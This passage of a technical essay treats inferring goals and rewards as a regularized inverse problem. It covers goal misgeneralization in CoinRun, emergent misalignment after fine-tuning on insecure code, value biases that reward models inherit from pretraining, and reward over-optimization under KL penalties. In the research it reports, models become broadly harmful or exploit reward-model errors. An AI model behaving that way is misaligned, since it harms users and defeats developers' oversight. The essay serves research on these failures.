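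Other research describes the bias as a preference for simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues set the parameters of untrained networks at random and examined the yes-or-no rules the networks computed. Simple rules appeared far more often than complex ones. They argued that this is why deep networks generalize well, since real data tend to have simple descriptions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds that the argument depends on the data. Images of a single handwritten digit, for example, vary in only about 7 to 13 dimensions, so a bias towards simple functions helps, but it would probably do harm on more random data.

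The goals of a large model are very different from yes-or-no rules. Nobody has a formula for what counts as simple for such a model, and even if someone found one, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests that simplicity alone wouldn't separate a person's values from her biases. The evidence about a large model's goals comes from experiments.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first demonstrations came from video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, but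 getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and compare it to the ambiguity of rewards in IRL. They argue that whether it happens depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, because nearly every complex task has a proxy that correlates with the intended goal. In one of their mazes, they rewarded a program for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, and no one had intended the program to favour colour.

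"Go right" is itself an inference from the CoinRun program's behaviour. A goal of running towards a tall wall would also explain much of that behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour one explanation over the other. They also found that the part of the program that chooses actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimates future reward.

More varied training data largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, the program learned to pursue them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) instead continued training a program on levels with moved coins, without indicating what earned a reward there, and reported that it learned to go for the coin.

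### Narrow and general solutions in language models

A similar ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow solution, "write insecure code", and a general one, "be harmful", and the models had moved some way towards the general one.

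Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions directly in 2026. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, report Soligo and Turner's group's explanation that the general solution is more stable and requires a smaller change to the parameters. Researchers can keep a model at the narrow solution by penalizing departures from the original model, but a little further training without the penalty brings the general solution back. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning resembles gradient descent on x + 2y = 4, which also ends at the solution nearest to its start.

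Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested how far the outcome depends on the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on Betley's insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and adds a correction of limited rank, meaning one that combines only a few patterns. On eight questions unrelated to code, 3.4% of answers were coherent but misaligned after LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. When they varied the rank in a separate series, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. They suggest that a low-rank correction lacks the capacity for a separate insecure-code mechanism, so training uses a harmful character that the model can already imitate.

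If the size of the change to the parameters determined which solution a network learns, penalizing that change should favour the general solution. Drake and Eberstadt added a Tikhonov penalty, λ||θ − θ₀||², to the error. It penalizes the squared distance of the parameters θ from their original values θ₀ instead of from zero. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.01, the share of insecure code (the narrow solution) fell from 9.9% to 0, but broad misalignment (the general solution) never rose above about 1%. This was a single series of runs on one dataset, so it doesn't refute Soligo and colleagues, but it counts against the idea that a small change to the parameters always favours the general solution.

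The training data matter at least as much. When Drake and Eberstadt trained on openly bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers. This may explain why *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the fine-tuning method makes little difference. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about that subject and about others. When the two rates are plotted against each other on a scale based on the normal distribution, the points fall close to a straight line, whose slope measures how far the behaviour spreads. Neither LoRA nor weight decay, the usual explicit penalty on large parameters, changed the slope by more than 0.13 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

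Restricting training to certain layers had a larger effect. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose 20% of the do-it-yourself answers are unsafe and further training raises the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%. The do-it-yourself rate then rises to about 42% with the steeper slope and about 32% with the shallower one. But when they trained models to flatter users, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

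Kaczér and colleagues looked for ways to teach a model the narrow behaviour without also teaching it the general one. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on subtly harmful legal advice, with one run per method.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Penalty on changes in the network's internal activity | 26.8% | 22.0% |
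| Adding an "evil" direction to the activity during training | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Mixing in 5% selected harmless examples | 0.8% | 21.7% |

The last method kept the narrow behaviour and removed nearly all of the general one. Kaczér and colleagues added harmless answers to the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. They call this regularization, but in the language of inverse problems it works more like a new measurement, because the added examples contradict "be harmful" but not "give bad legal advice". The few randomly placed coins in CoinRun worked the same way.

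Small properties of the data can distort such results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the same models misaligned again.

### What pretraining contributes

One possible reason harmfulness in general is so easy to reach is that language models learn to imitate many characters during pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, on huge amounts of text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account in which insecure code is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards malicious characters. The paper adds that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters apart.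 *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets earlier experiments as suggesting that models can infer general properties of whatever process produced their fine-tuning data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model turns into an evil character. They compared 822 test questions with the fine-tuning data, measuring similarity by the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that they had only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average. On this account, the bias is the ordinary tendency to give similar inputs similar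 outputs. Pretraining still matters, because it determines which inputs the model represents as similar.

Some experiments vary the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which the researchers controlled everything the model saw. For harder tasks, how far narrow misbehaviour spread depended on how much of it the pretraining data had contained.

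Pretraining also affects reward models, which are supposed to represent what people want. Developers build them by training a pretrained language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one based on Llama to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same choices. Across the ten models, those based on Llama scored words about achievement relatively higher, and those based on Gemma scored words about relationships relatively higher. The original language models differ in the same way before any training on human choices. When Christian and colleagues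 trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". People's choices did not fully determine the reward, and the text each company had used for pretraining helped determine the rest.

### Is human text a good prior over human values?

The strongest argument for using pretrained language models is that they can propose goals nobody listed in advance. Earlier methods were weakest here, since Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases beforehand, and Orseau and colleagues' program could consider only four balloons as goals. A language model learns from text in which people constantly describe what they want and where they go wrong. Such text might also supply the shared normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people use to judge each other. For example, a model trained on many accounts of people trying to give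 up smoking has evidence that a smoker who says he wants to quit means it, and little evidence for the reversed pair, in which he wants the opposite of everything he seems to want.

Several recent systems use language models in this way. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model write hypotheses about someone's preferences and updates their probabilities with each observed action. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) infers goals from conversation, without a fixed list of goals. *Masked IRL* (2025) describes reward learning as "fundamentally ill-posed" and uses spoken or written instructions to work out which features of a demonstration matter. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write reward functions as code, which people can read and check. The resulting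 rewards were highly accurate on simulated robots, simple grid worlds and phone apps.

In these tests the goal was usually clear and the researchers knew it, so the results show that language models guess well about ordinary tasks, but not how well they would do with a person whose values are unusual or conflict with her habits. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a program that helps people steer a robot arm. The program asks a language model many times what the person might be trying to do, drops goals proposed only once, and weights each remaining goal by its share of the remaining proposals. Suppose someone reaches into a kitchen cupboard and the model proposes coffee 12 times, tea 7 times and medicine once. The program drops medicine and gives coffee a weight of 0.63 and tea 0.37. If she wants her medicine, nothing she does with the joystick can raise its weight until the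 program asks for new proposals. This prior measures how typical a goal is, but a person with an unusual goal may need help just as much.

The language model often supplies the forward map as well. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), it predicts what a person would do under each possible goal. In *AutoToM* (2025), it provides both the hypotheses and the probabilities that link them to behaviour. If the training text contains a false belief about people, that belief could affect both the prior and the forward map, and neither would correct the other.

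A model may predict accurately what people want and still not act on it, so the experiments on emergent misalignment and those of Tice and colleagues, which measure behavior, test the claim only indirectly. Reward models test it more directly, because they are built to represent human preferences. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that "human text" contains at least two priors, and nobody at either company is known to have decided to rank love above freedom or the reverse.

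### Working with a bias that nobody wrote down

Anyone who reads λ||x||² can work out which answer it selects, and Jin's theorem gives the limit the method converges to as the data improve. No comparable statement exists for a large network. Researchers have to discover its bias by testing the trained model in situations where the training data don't determine the answer, and they can test only the situations they think of.

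Engineers can also change the bias without meaning to. They choose LoRA because it uses fewer computing resources, but in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, it was also the method that made the model broadly misaligned. Developers who choose between Llama and Gemma based on performance are also choosing between two sets of values.

Direct attempts to correct the bias have had mixed results. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model while blocking the part of its internal activity associated with harmful characters. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the harmful direction while it trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. They think that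 training pushed the parameters harder towards the harmful direction to compensate. Li and colleagues found a harmful direction in one model and removed it from another trained on different data, and misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. In each case the researchers had a plausible idea of what the bias was, but they had to run the experiment to learn what changing it would do.

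## How strongly should an assumption weigh against the data?

Developers can discover a neural network's bias only by experiment, but someone who writes down a penalty can set its strength, λ, exactly. They still have to decide what value λ should have.

Suppose an instrument measures two quantities that are both really 1. It records the first at full strength and the second at a hundredth of its strength, and each reading is 0.1 too high, so the readings are 1.1 and 0.11. Tikhonov's method then gives these estimates:

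| λ | First quantity | Second quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With no penalty, the method fits the readings perfectly but turns an error of 0.1 into an error of 10. With λ = 10, it returns little more than the assumption that both quantities are close to zero. With λ = 0.01, the first estimate is good, but the second still comes mostly from the penalty.

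TU Berlin's *Regularization* splits the total error into bias caused by the penalty and data error caused by noise. As the penalty weight λ falls, the bias shrinks and the data error grows. We can't choose λ simply by minimizing the total error, because the bias depends on the true solution, which is unknown. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) notes that finding the best λ requires hard-to-get information about that solution.

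### Rules for choosing λ

Morozov's discrepancy principle chooses λ using the noise level δ, the size of the error in the data. The true solution misses the readings by δ, so a closer fit would be fitting the noise. The rule therefore picks the largest λ that keeps the misfit within δ, or within a limit slightly above it. In the example, the two errors of 0.1 have a combined length of 0.14, so δ is 0.14. The rule then picks a λ of about 0.09 and returns 1.01 and 0.01. Jin proves that Tikhonov's method with this rule converges to the minimum-norm solution as δ goes to zero.

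Two other popular rules need only the data. For the L-curve, an engineer plots the size of the solution against the misfit on logarithmic scales for many values of λ. The curve often looks like an L, and the engineer picks the λ at its corner. In cross-validation, the engineer leaves out some of the data and picks the λ whose solution best predicts them. The standard shortcut, generalized cross-validation, calculates a score for each λ without refitting to subsets of the data.

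In the example, this score is best near λ = 0.01 but only about 1% worse at λ = 0, where the second estimate is 11. *Hybrid GKB Methods for X-Ray Tomography Problems with Unmatched Back Projector* (2026) notes that the method has difficulty when the score is flat. *Automatic Penalty Parameter Selection by Residual Whiteness Principle (RWP) and GCV* (2025) notes that the method can pick too small a λ and fit the noise. A corrected version reduces this risk but adds a robustness setting, between 0 and 1, that someone has to choose.

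The rules can give considerably different values. *Automatic regularization parameter choice for tomography using a double model approach* (2026) compared them on an X-ray scan of a walnut. The L-curve gave 0.000021 and the discrepancy principle gave 0.0000088. The paper's own method, which accounts for what the user wants from the image, gave a value about 24 times smaller than the L-curve's. The paper doesn't claim that any of the three is best in general. It also calls its use of the discrepancy principle an "oracle setting", because engineers rarely know the noise level accurately.

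All these rules set only the strength of a penalty, so the choice of penalty still matters. If x + 2y is measured as 4, with a possible error of 0.5, the discrepancy principle gives x = 0.7 and y = 1.4 when the penalty is the sum of squares, but x = 0 and y = 1.75 when it is the sum of absolute values.

### Bakushinskii's veto

In 1984 Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that if inversion is discontinuous, no rule that sets the assumption's weight from the data alone can guarantee that the regularized solutions converge to the right answer as the noise shrinks to zero. Mathematicians call this the Bakushinskii veto.

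The ripple in the differentiation example, which hardly changed the curve but greatly changed its slope, shows why. A good rule has to keep the ripple if it is real and the data are perfect, but remove it if the true curve is smooth and the ripple is noise. The recorded curve is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the curve must treat them alike. Someone who knows the noise level can tell whether noise could have produced the ripple.

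The proof extends this to a series of curves. Suppose a rule always converges, and give it perfect data. The data stay the same however small we say the noise is, so the rule's answer stays the same too. It can therefore converge to the true solution only if it is exactly right from the start. Now take a series of curves whose ripples get lower but steeper. Each curve is perfect data for its own slope, so the rule must return that slope exactly. Each is also a noisy version of the smooth curve, with less noise each time, so the rule's answers must approach the smooth curve's slope. Both can be true only if curves that approach each other always have slopes that approach each other, which would mean the problem was stable to begin with.

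The veto applies to the worst case, and rules that don't use the noise level often work well in practice. The worst noise looks like something the forward map could have produced. Many forward maps smooth out detail, while measurement errors tend to be rough and random, so a rule can often separate the errors from the map's output. *Convergence of Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Convex Tikhonov Regularisation* (Kindermann and Raik, 2019) proves convergence for several such rules under restrictions on the noise. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) describes its own restrictions as "very often satisfied". *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) shows that the veto doesn't hold in general for random noise.

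The veto also doesn't apply to problems with finitely many unknowns, which are the only kind a computer solves. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) reports the counterargument that a finite solution approximates the solution to the original infinite problem only if we know how much the finite version leaves out, which is also outside information.

Repeated measurement is another way to avoid the veto. Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018), in *Beyond the Bakushinskii veto*, average n independent readings of the same quantity, estimate the remaining error from their spread, and use that estimate in the discrepancy principle. They prove that the probability of a large error goes to zero as n grows, whatever the distribution of the noise. The readings must be right on average, and the hidden cause must stay the same while the engineer collects them.

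### How often do people fail to act on their values?

When an observer infers values from behaviour, the noise level corresponds to how often people fail to act on their values, which β measures in the Boltzmann model. Harrach and colleagues write about physical measurements, but an observer might hope to estimate β in the same way, by watching the same choice many times.

This doesn't work. A hundred thermometer readings give an average and a separate spread, but a hundred choices between A and B give only the share of times the person picked A, which determines the spread. If the share is 73%, the observer learns only that β(r(A) − r(B)) is about 1. This obstacle is more basic than Bakushinskii's, which concerns unstable problems and unfavourable noise, because here even perfect data contain only the product of β and the reward.

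Cross-validation can't determine the rationality parameter β and the penalty weight λ separately. Suppose an observer fits Boltzmann rewards r with the Tikhonov penalty λ||r||². The fit to the choices depends only on u = βr, and the penalty in terms of u is (λ/β²)||u||². Testing predictions on held-out choices can therefore help to set only the ratio λ/β². For example, β = 1 with λ = 1 makes exactly the same predictions as β = 0.1 with λ = 0.01, although the second pair gives rewards ten times as large.

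If the rewards stay the same, we can infer from the data how β changes. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time at lunch and 56% of the time late at night. The log-odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so her β at night is a quarter of its value at lunch, provided she likes A and B as much at night as at lunch.

Disagreement between annotators, the people paid to compare a model's answers, is also hard to interpret because it can come from mistakes or from different preferences. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. If all the annotators wanted the same thing and made independent mistakes at the same rate, 72% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 17% of the time. But they would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes and about 17% of them always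 preferred the answer that the rest rejected.

### Tasks with a known goal

An observer who knows the reward for a task can work out β from how well people do the task. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), β can't be identified without such a calibration task, and the usual model sets it to 1.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested calibration in simulated grid worlds. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions, asked for feedback five times on each, and chose the β that made the feedback most likely. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward function. When the simulated people chose carelessly, the fitted β worked much better than a β of 1 and almost as well as the true β. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases that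 the Boltzmann model doesn't describe.

Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose A is 1 better than B and someone picks B by mistake. With β = 1, this choice favours the opposite ranking, in which B is 1 better, by 2.7 to 1. With β = 5, the ratio is 148 to 1. They therefore advise guessing low when a good estimate isn't available. In the formula with λ/β², a low β has the same effect on predictions as a strong penalty, so guessing low means trusting the data less.

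Another safeguard, which the survey traces to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, is to assume that people choose completely at random 10% of the time. A single choice between two answers can then favour one ranking over the other by at most 19 to 1.

Calibration replaces one assumption with another, that people are as careful about their own lives as they are about a goal a researcher has given them. Ghosal and colleagues themselves argue that β differs between kinds of feedback, because demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and gives each judgment its own β according to how reliable it is likely to be, which requires someone to decide what makes a judgment unreliable.

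### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually add a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this stage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026.

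Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y to some question, π₀(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward model's score. The developer looks for the π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀)

where KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. Most papers call the coefficient β, but it is a regularization strength and has nothing to do with rationality. Now define

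π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ log Z − λ KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' theorem. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. A large λ makes the evidence weak, so the model changes little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Korbak and colleagues also say the penalty serves a purpose even with a perfect reward model, because without it the language model would learn to give only its single best answer and lose the variety in its language.

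The formula also shows that adjusting λ can correct for a wrong β, as long as the true β is the same for every judgment. If the annotators' true β is 0.5 and the developer assumes 1, every inferred reward is half as large as it should be, and halving λ gives exactly the policy that the correct rewards would have given. A developer who adjusts λ by looking at the results therefore doesn't need to know this shared β. But if people judge medical answers less reliably than jokes, β differs between the two, and no single λ corrects both.

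A reward model can also be wrong about which answer is better. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better one 9.99%, and a bad one 0.01%. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answer at 0 and the better one at 1, but it scores the bad one at 10.

| λ | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
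| 5 | 88% | 12% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 83% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

As λ falls, the model gives the better answer more often at first, but then the bad answer displaces it. No value of λ makes the model give the better answer more than 17% of the time. If the bad answer's score were corrected to 0, λ could be set to 0.1, and the model would give the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage an imperfect reward can do but doesn't fix the reward.

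### When the reward model makes extreme errors

How well the penalty limits the damage depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward model's score as the true value of an answer plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reference model's answers have heavy-tailed errors and light-tailed true values, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, yet are no more useful than it is.

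One such policy makes errors above some large size t occur with probability 1/t. This raises the average error by about 1 or more, however large t is. The table compares the divergence for light-tailed errors, where the original probability of an error above t is exp(−t), and heavy-tailed errors, where it is 1/t³. The last column uses a different penalty, the Rényi divergence of order 2.

| t | New probability of an error above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi, heavy tail |
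|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.002 | 9.2 |

With a heavy tail, the KL penalty almost vanishes as the errors become rarer and larger, but the gain in score remains. With a light tail, the penalty stays close to 1.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without limit as λ goes to zero. The result can fail if errors depend on true value. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers, so selecting for a high score brings no improvement in the limit.

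The reward models that Kwa et al. tested in "Catastrophic Goodhart" appeared mostly light-tailed. For example, they scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but a policy that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search all possible texts, so more extreme ones may exist. They think errors and true value are probably not independent in practice, which would explain why earlier experiments found that too much optimization made models worse even without heavy tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far.

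Other researchers have looked for a better penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting when developers train on a fixed set of comparisons. It proposes a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), whereas the Rényi divergence averages a power of it, so the Rényi divergence increases sharply when a very rare answer becomes much more common.

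Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Common reward models seem light-tailed, so they raised the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which makes the tails heavy but keeps the scores in the same order. They judged the results with a stronger reward model that wasn't used in training. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. However, the researchers kept the penalty coefficient at 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty. Limiting how far the score can rise also doesn't ensure that the answers improve.

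Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that theory offers little help in choosing the coefficient. Some developers adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target, but then they have to choose the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that a KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the divergence reaches a set value. For the same divergence, the penalty produced higher reward-model scores but no more true reward. To know when to stop, a developer needs a second measure of quality, such as fresh human judgments or the stronger reward model that Zhang and colleagues used, and that measure has its own errors.

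Some developers now leave the penalty out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work from 2025 that omitted it when training models to reason, using rewards based on fixed rules instead of a model of human preferences. If such rules produce fewer errors than a reward model, λ would be smaller under the discrepancy principle.

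## What do the added assumptions put into the answer?

The regularization strength λ matters only where a change to the answer affects both the fit and the penalty. Changes within the null space don't affect the fit, so only the penalty is left to minimize there. The regularizer therefore determines this part of the answer as completely when λ is 0.001 as when it is 10.

The data can still affect that part indirectly. Suppose we measure x + 2y and replace the sum of squares with the penalty (x − y)², which favours equal values. A reading of 4 gives x = y = 1.33, and a reading of 5 gives x = y = 1.67. The component along the null space direction (2, −1) grows with the reading, but only because we assumed x and y are alike. In directions the data do not constrain, the regularizer supplies the whole answer, including any rule that links the answer to the data.

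### False structures in medical images

An MRI scanner records an image as a set of wave patterns, called spatial frequencies, that add up to the picture. Skipping some frequencies makes the scan faster but puts them in the null space. Many programs fill them in with a neural network trained on earlier scans. If the network adds a structure that isn't in the patient, researchers call it a hallucination.

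Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, show how to isolate the part of an image that the scan could not have supplied. Write θ for the reconstructed image, H for the forward map and H⁺ for its pseudoinverse, which returns the smallest image that fits a scan. Applying H to θ simulates a scan of the reconstructed image, and applying H⁺ to the result keeps only what such a scan can record:

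measured part = H⁺Hθ
null part = θ − H⁺Hθ

For x + 2y = 4, the pseudoinverse H⁺ gives (0.8, 1.6), which is the measured part of every solution. Subtracting it from (0, 2) leaves a null part of (−0.8, 0.4), and subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (1.2, −0.6). If the truth is (2, 1) and a program returns (0, 2), its error in the null space is (−2, 1). In Bhadra and colleagues' simplified MRI model, applying H⁺ means setting the skipped frequencies to zero, so the null part is exactly those frequencies. Their general definition also counts as null the directions that the scanner measures too weakly to recover reliably.

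A hallucination map shows how the null part of the reconstruction differs from that of the true image, wherever the program has put something in the null part. The pseudoinverse leaves the null part empty, so by this definition it never hallucinates, but its image can still be badly wrong because of what it leaves out. Drawing the map requires the true image, because the scan contains no information about the null part.

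Bhadra and colleagues trained a network on 2,500 images of adult brains and had it reconstruct new images from about a third of the frequencies. On adult brains, the network produced less false structure than two methods that learn nothing from earlier scans, both of which smoothed away fine detail. On scans of children with epilepsy, taken on different machines, the network lost this advantage and produced false structures. In the adult tests, all three methods produced one of the same false structures. It came from simulated measurement errors, not from any prior, and the hallucination map correctly left it out.

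Checking that an image fits the scan doesn't catch such errors. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) notes that neither this check nor the usual image-quality scores directly test whether visible details are true. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, which uses a neural network to speed up MRI. Image quality matched or exceeded that of a standard scan in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. In two patients the artifacts could have passed for signs of disease, but other scans of the same patients showed no lesions there. Better-looking images were therefore not always more accurate, though some of the artifacts may be due to the faster scan rather than the network.

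Iagaru and colleagues prove that a better network can't remove the problem. They call the realistic images that agree with a scan, to within the noise, its feasible set. If two images in the set are a distance d apart, either could have produced the scan, so any single image a program returns must be at least d/2 from one of them. For x + 2y = 4, suppose neither x nor y can be negative. The feasible set is then the line segment from (0, 2) to (4, 0), which is 4.47 long, so every method risks an error of at least 2.24. Choosing the midpoint, (2, 1), limits the error to 2.24, while the Tikhonov solution, (0.8, 1.6), could be wrong by 3.58.

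They also show how to estimate the size of the feasible set without knowing the true image. A researcher takes a collection of realistic images, simulates a scan of each, keeps the images whose simulated scans match the patient's scan, and measures the largest distance between any two of them. The estimate may be too small but not too large, because it covers only the variation in the collection. If no image in the collection contains a certain rare tumour, the estimate won't account for that tumour.

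### Rewards that fit equally well but predict differently

The mathematics of false structures in scans is similar to that of inferred rewards, though neither Bhadra and colleagues nor Rawat and Rust make the comparison. When we infer a Boltzmann-rational person's rewards, we can't determine the potential shaping from their behaviour, just as we can't determine the skipped frequencies from a scan's data. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, the inferred rewards are log π(a|s), which fit the behaviour perfectly but can predict the wrong behaviour once actions lead to different situations than before.

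For example, suppose that on a free day the commuter either stays at home or walks to a museum. There she sees either the free collection or a special exhibition, and then the day ends. She goes to the museum on 73% of free days and chooses the exhibition on 73% of her visits. Let β be 1, ignore discounting, and set the reward for staying at home at 0. The log-odds of setting out are 1, and they equal the reward for the walk plus the value of being at the museum:

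r(walk) + log(exp(r(free)) + exp(r(exhibition))) = 1

Her choices at the museum show that the exhibition is worth 1 more to her than the free collection, but not what either is worth compared with staying at home.

| Assumption | Walk | Free collection | Exhibition | Chance that she sets out if the museum is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards are log π | 1 | −1.31 | −0.31 | 73% |
| Free collection is worth 0 | −0.31 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
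| Free collection is worth 2 | −2.31 | 2 | 3 | 9% |

(The log π rewards include an extra 1.31 for both choices at home, which makes staying there worth 0 and changes no prediction.)

All three reward functions fit her behaviour perfectly. If she knows the museum is closed, only the walk can attract her, so predictions of what she will do depend on the walk's reward, which her behaviour didn't determine. Someone who reads the table as a description of her values will conclude either that she loves the walk or that she puts up with it for the art, depending on the reward function.

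With the log π rewards, the model predicts that she will set out for a closed museum as often as for an open one. The action probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so with these rewards every situation has a value of log 1, or 0. Where an action leads then makes no difference, and the model wrongly predicts the same behaviour in every environment.

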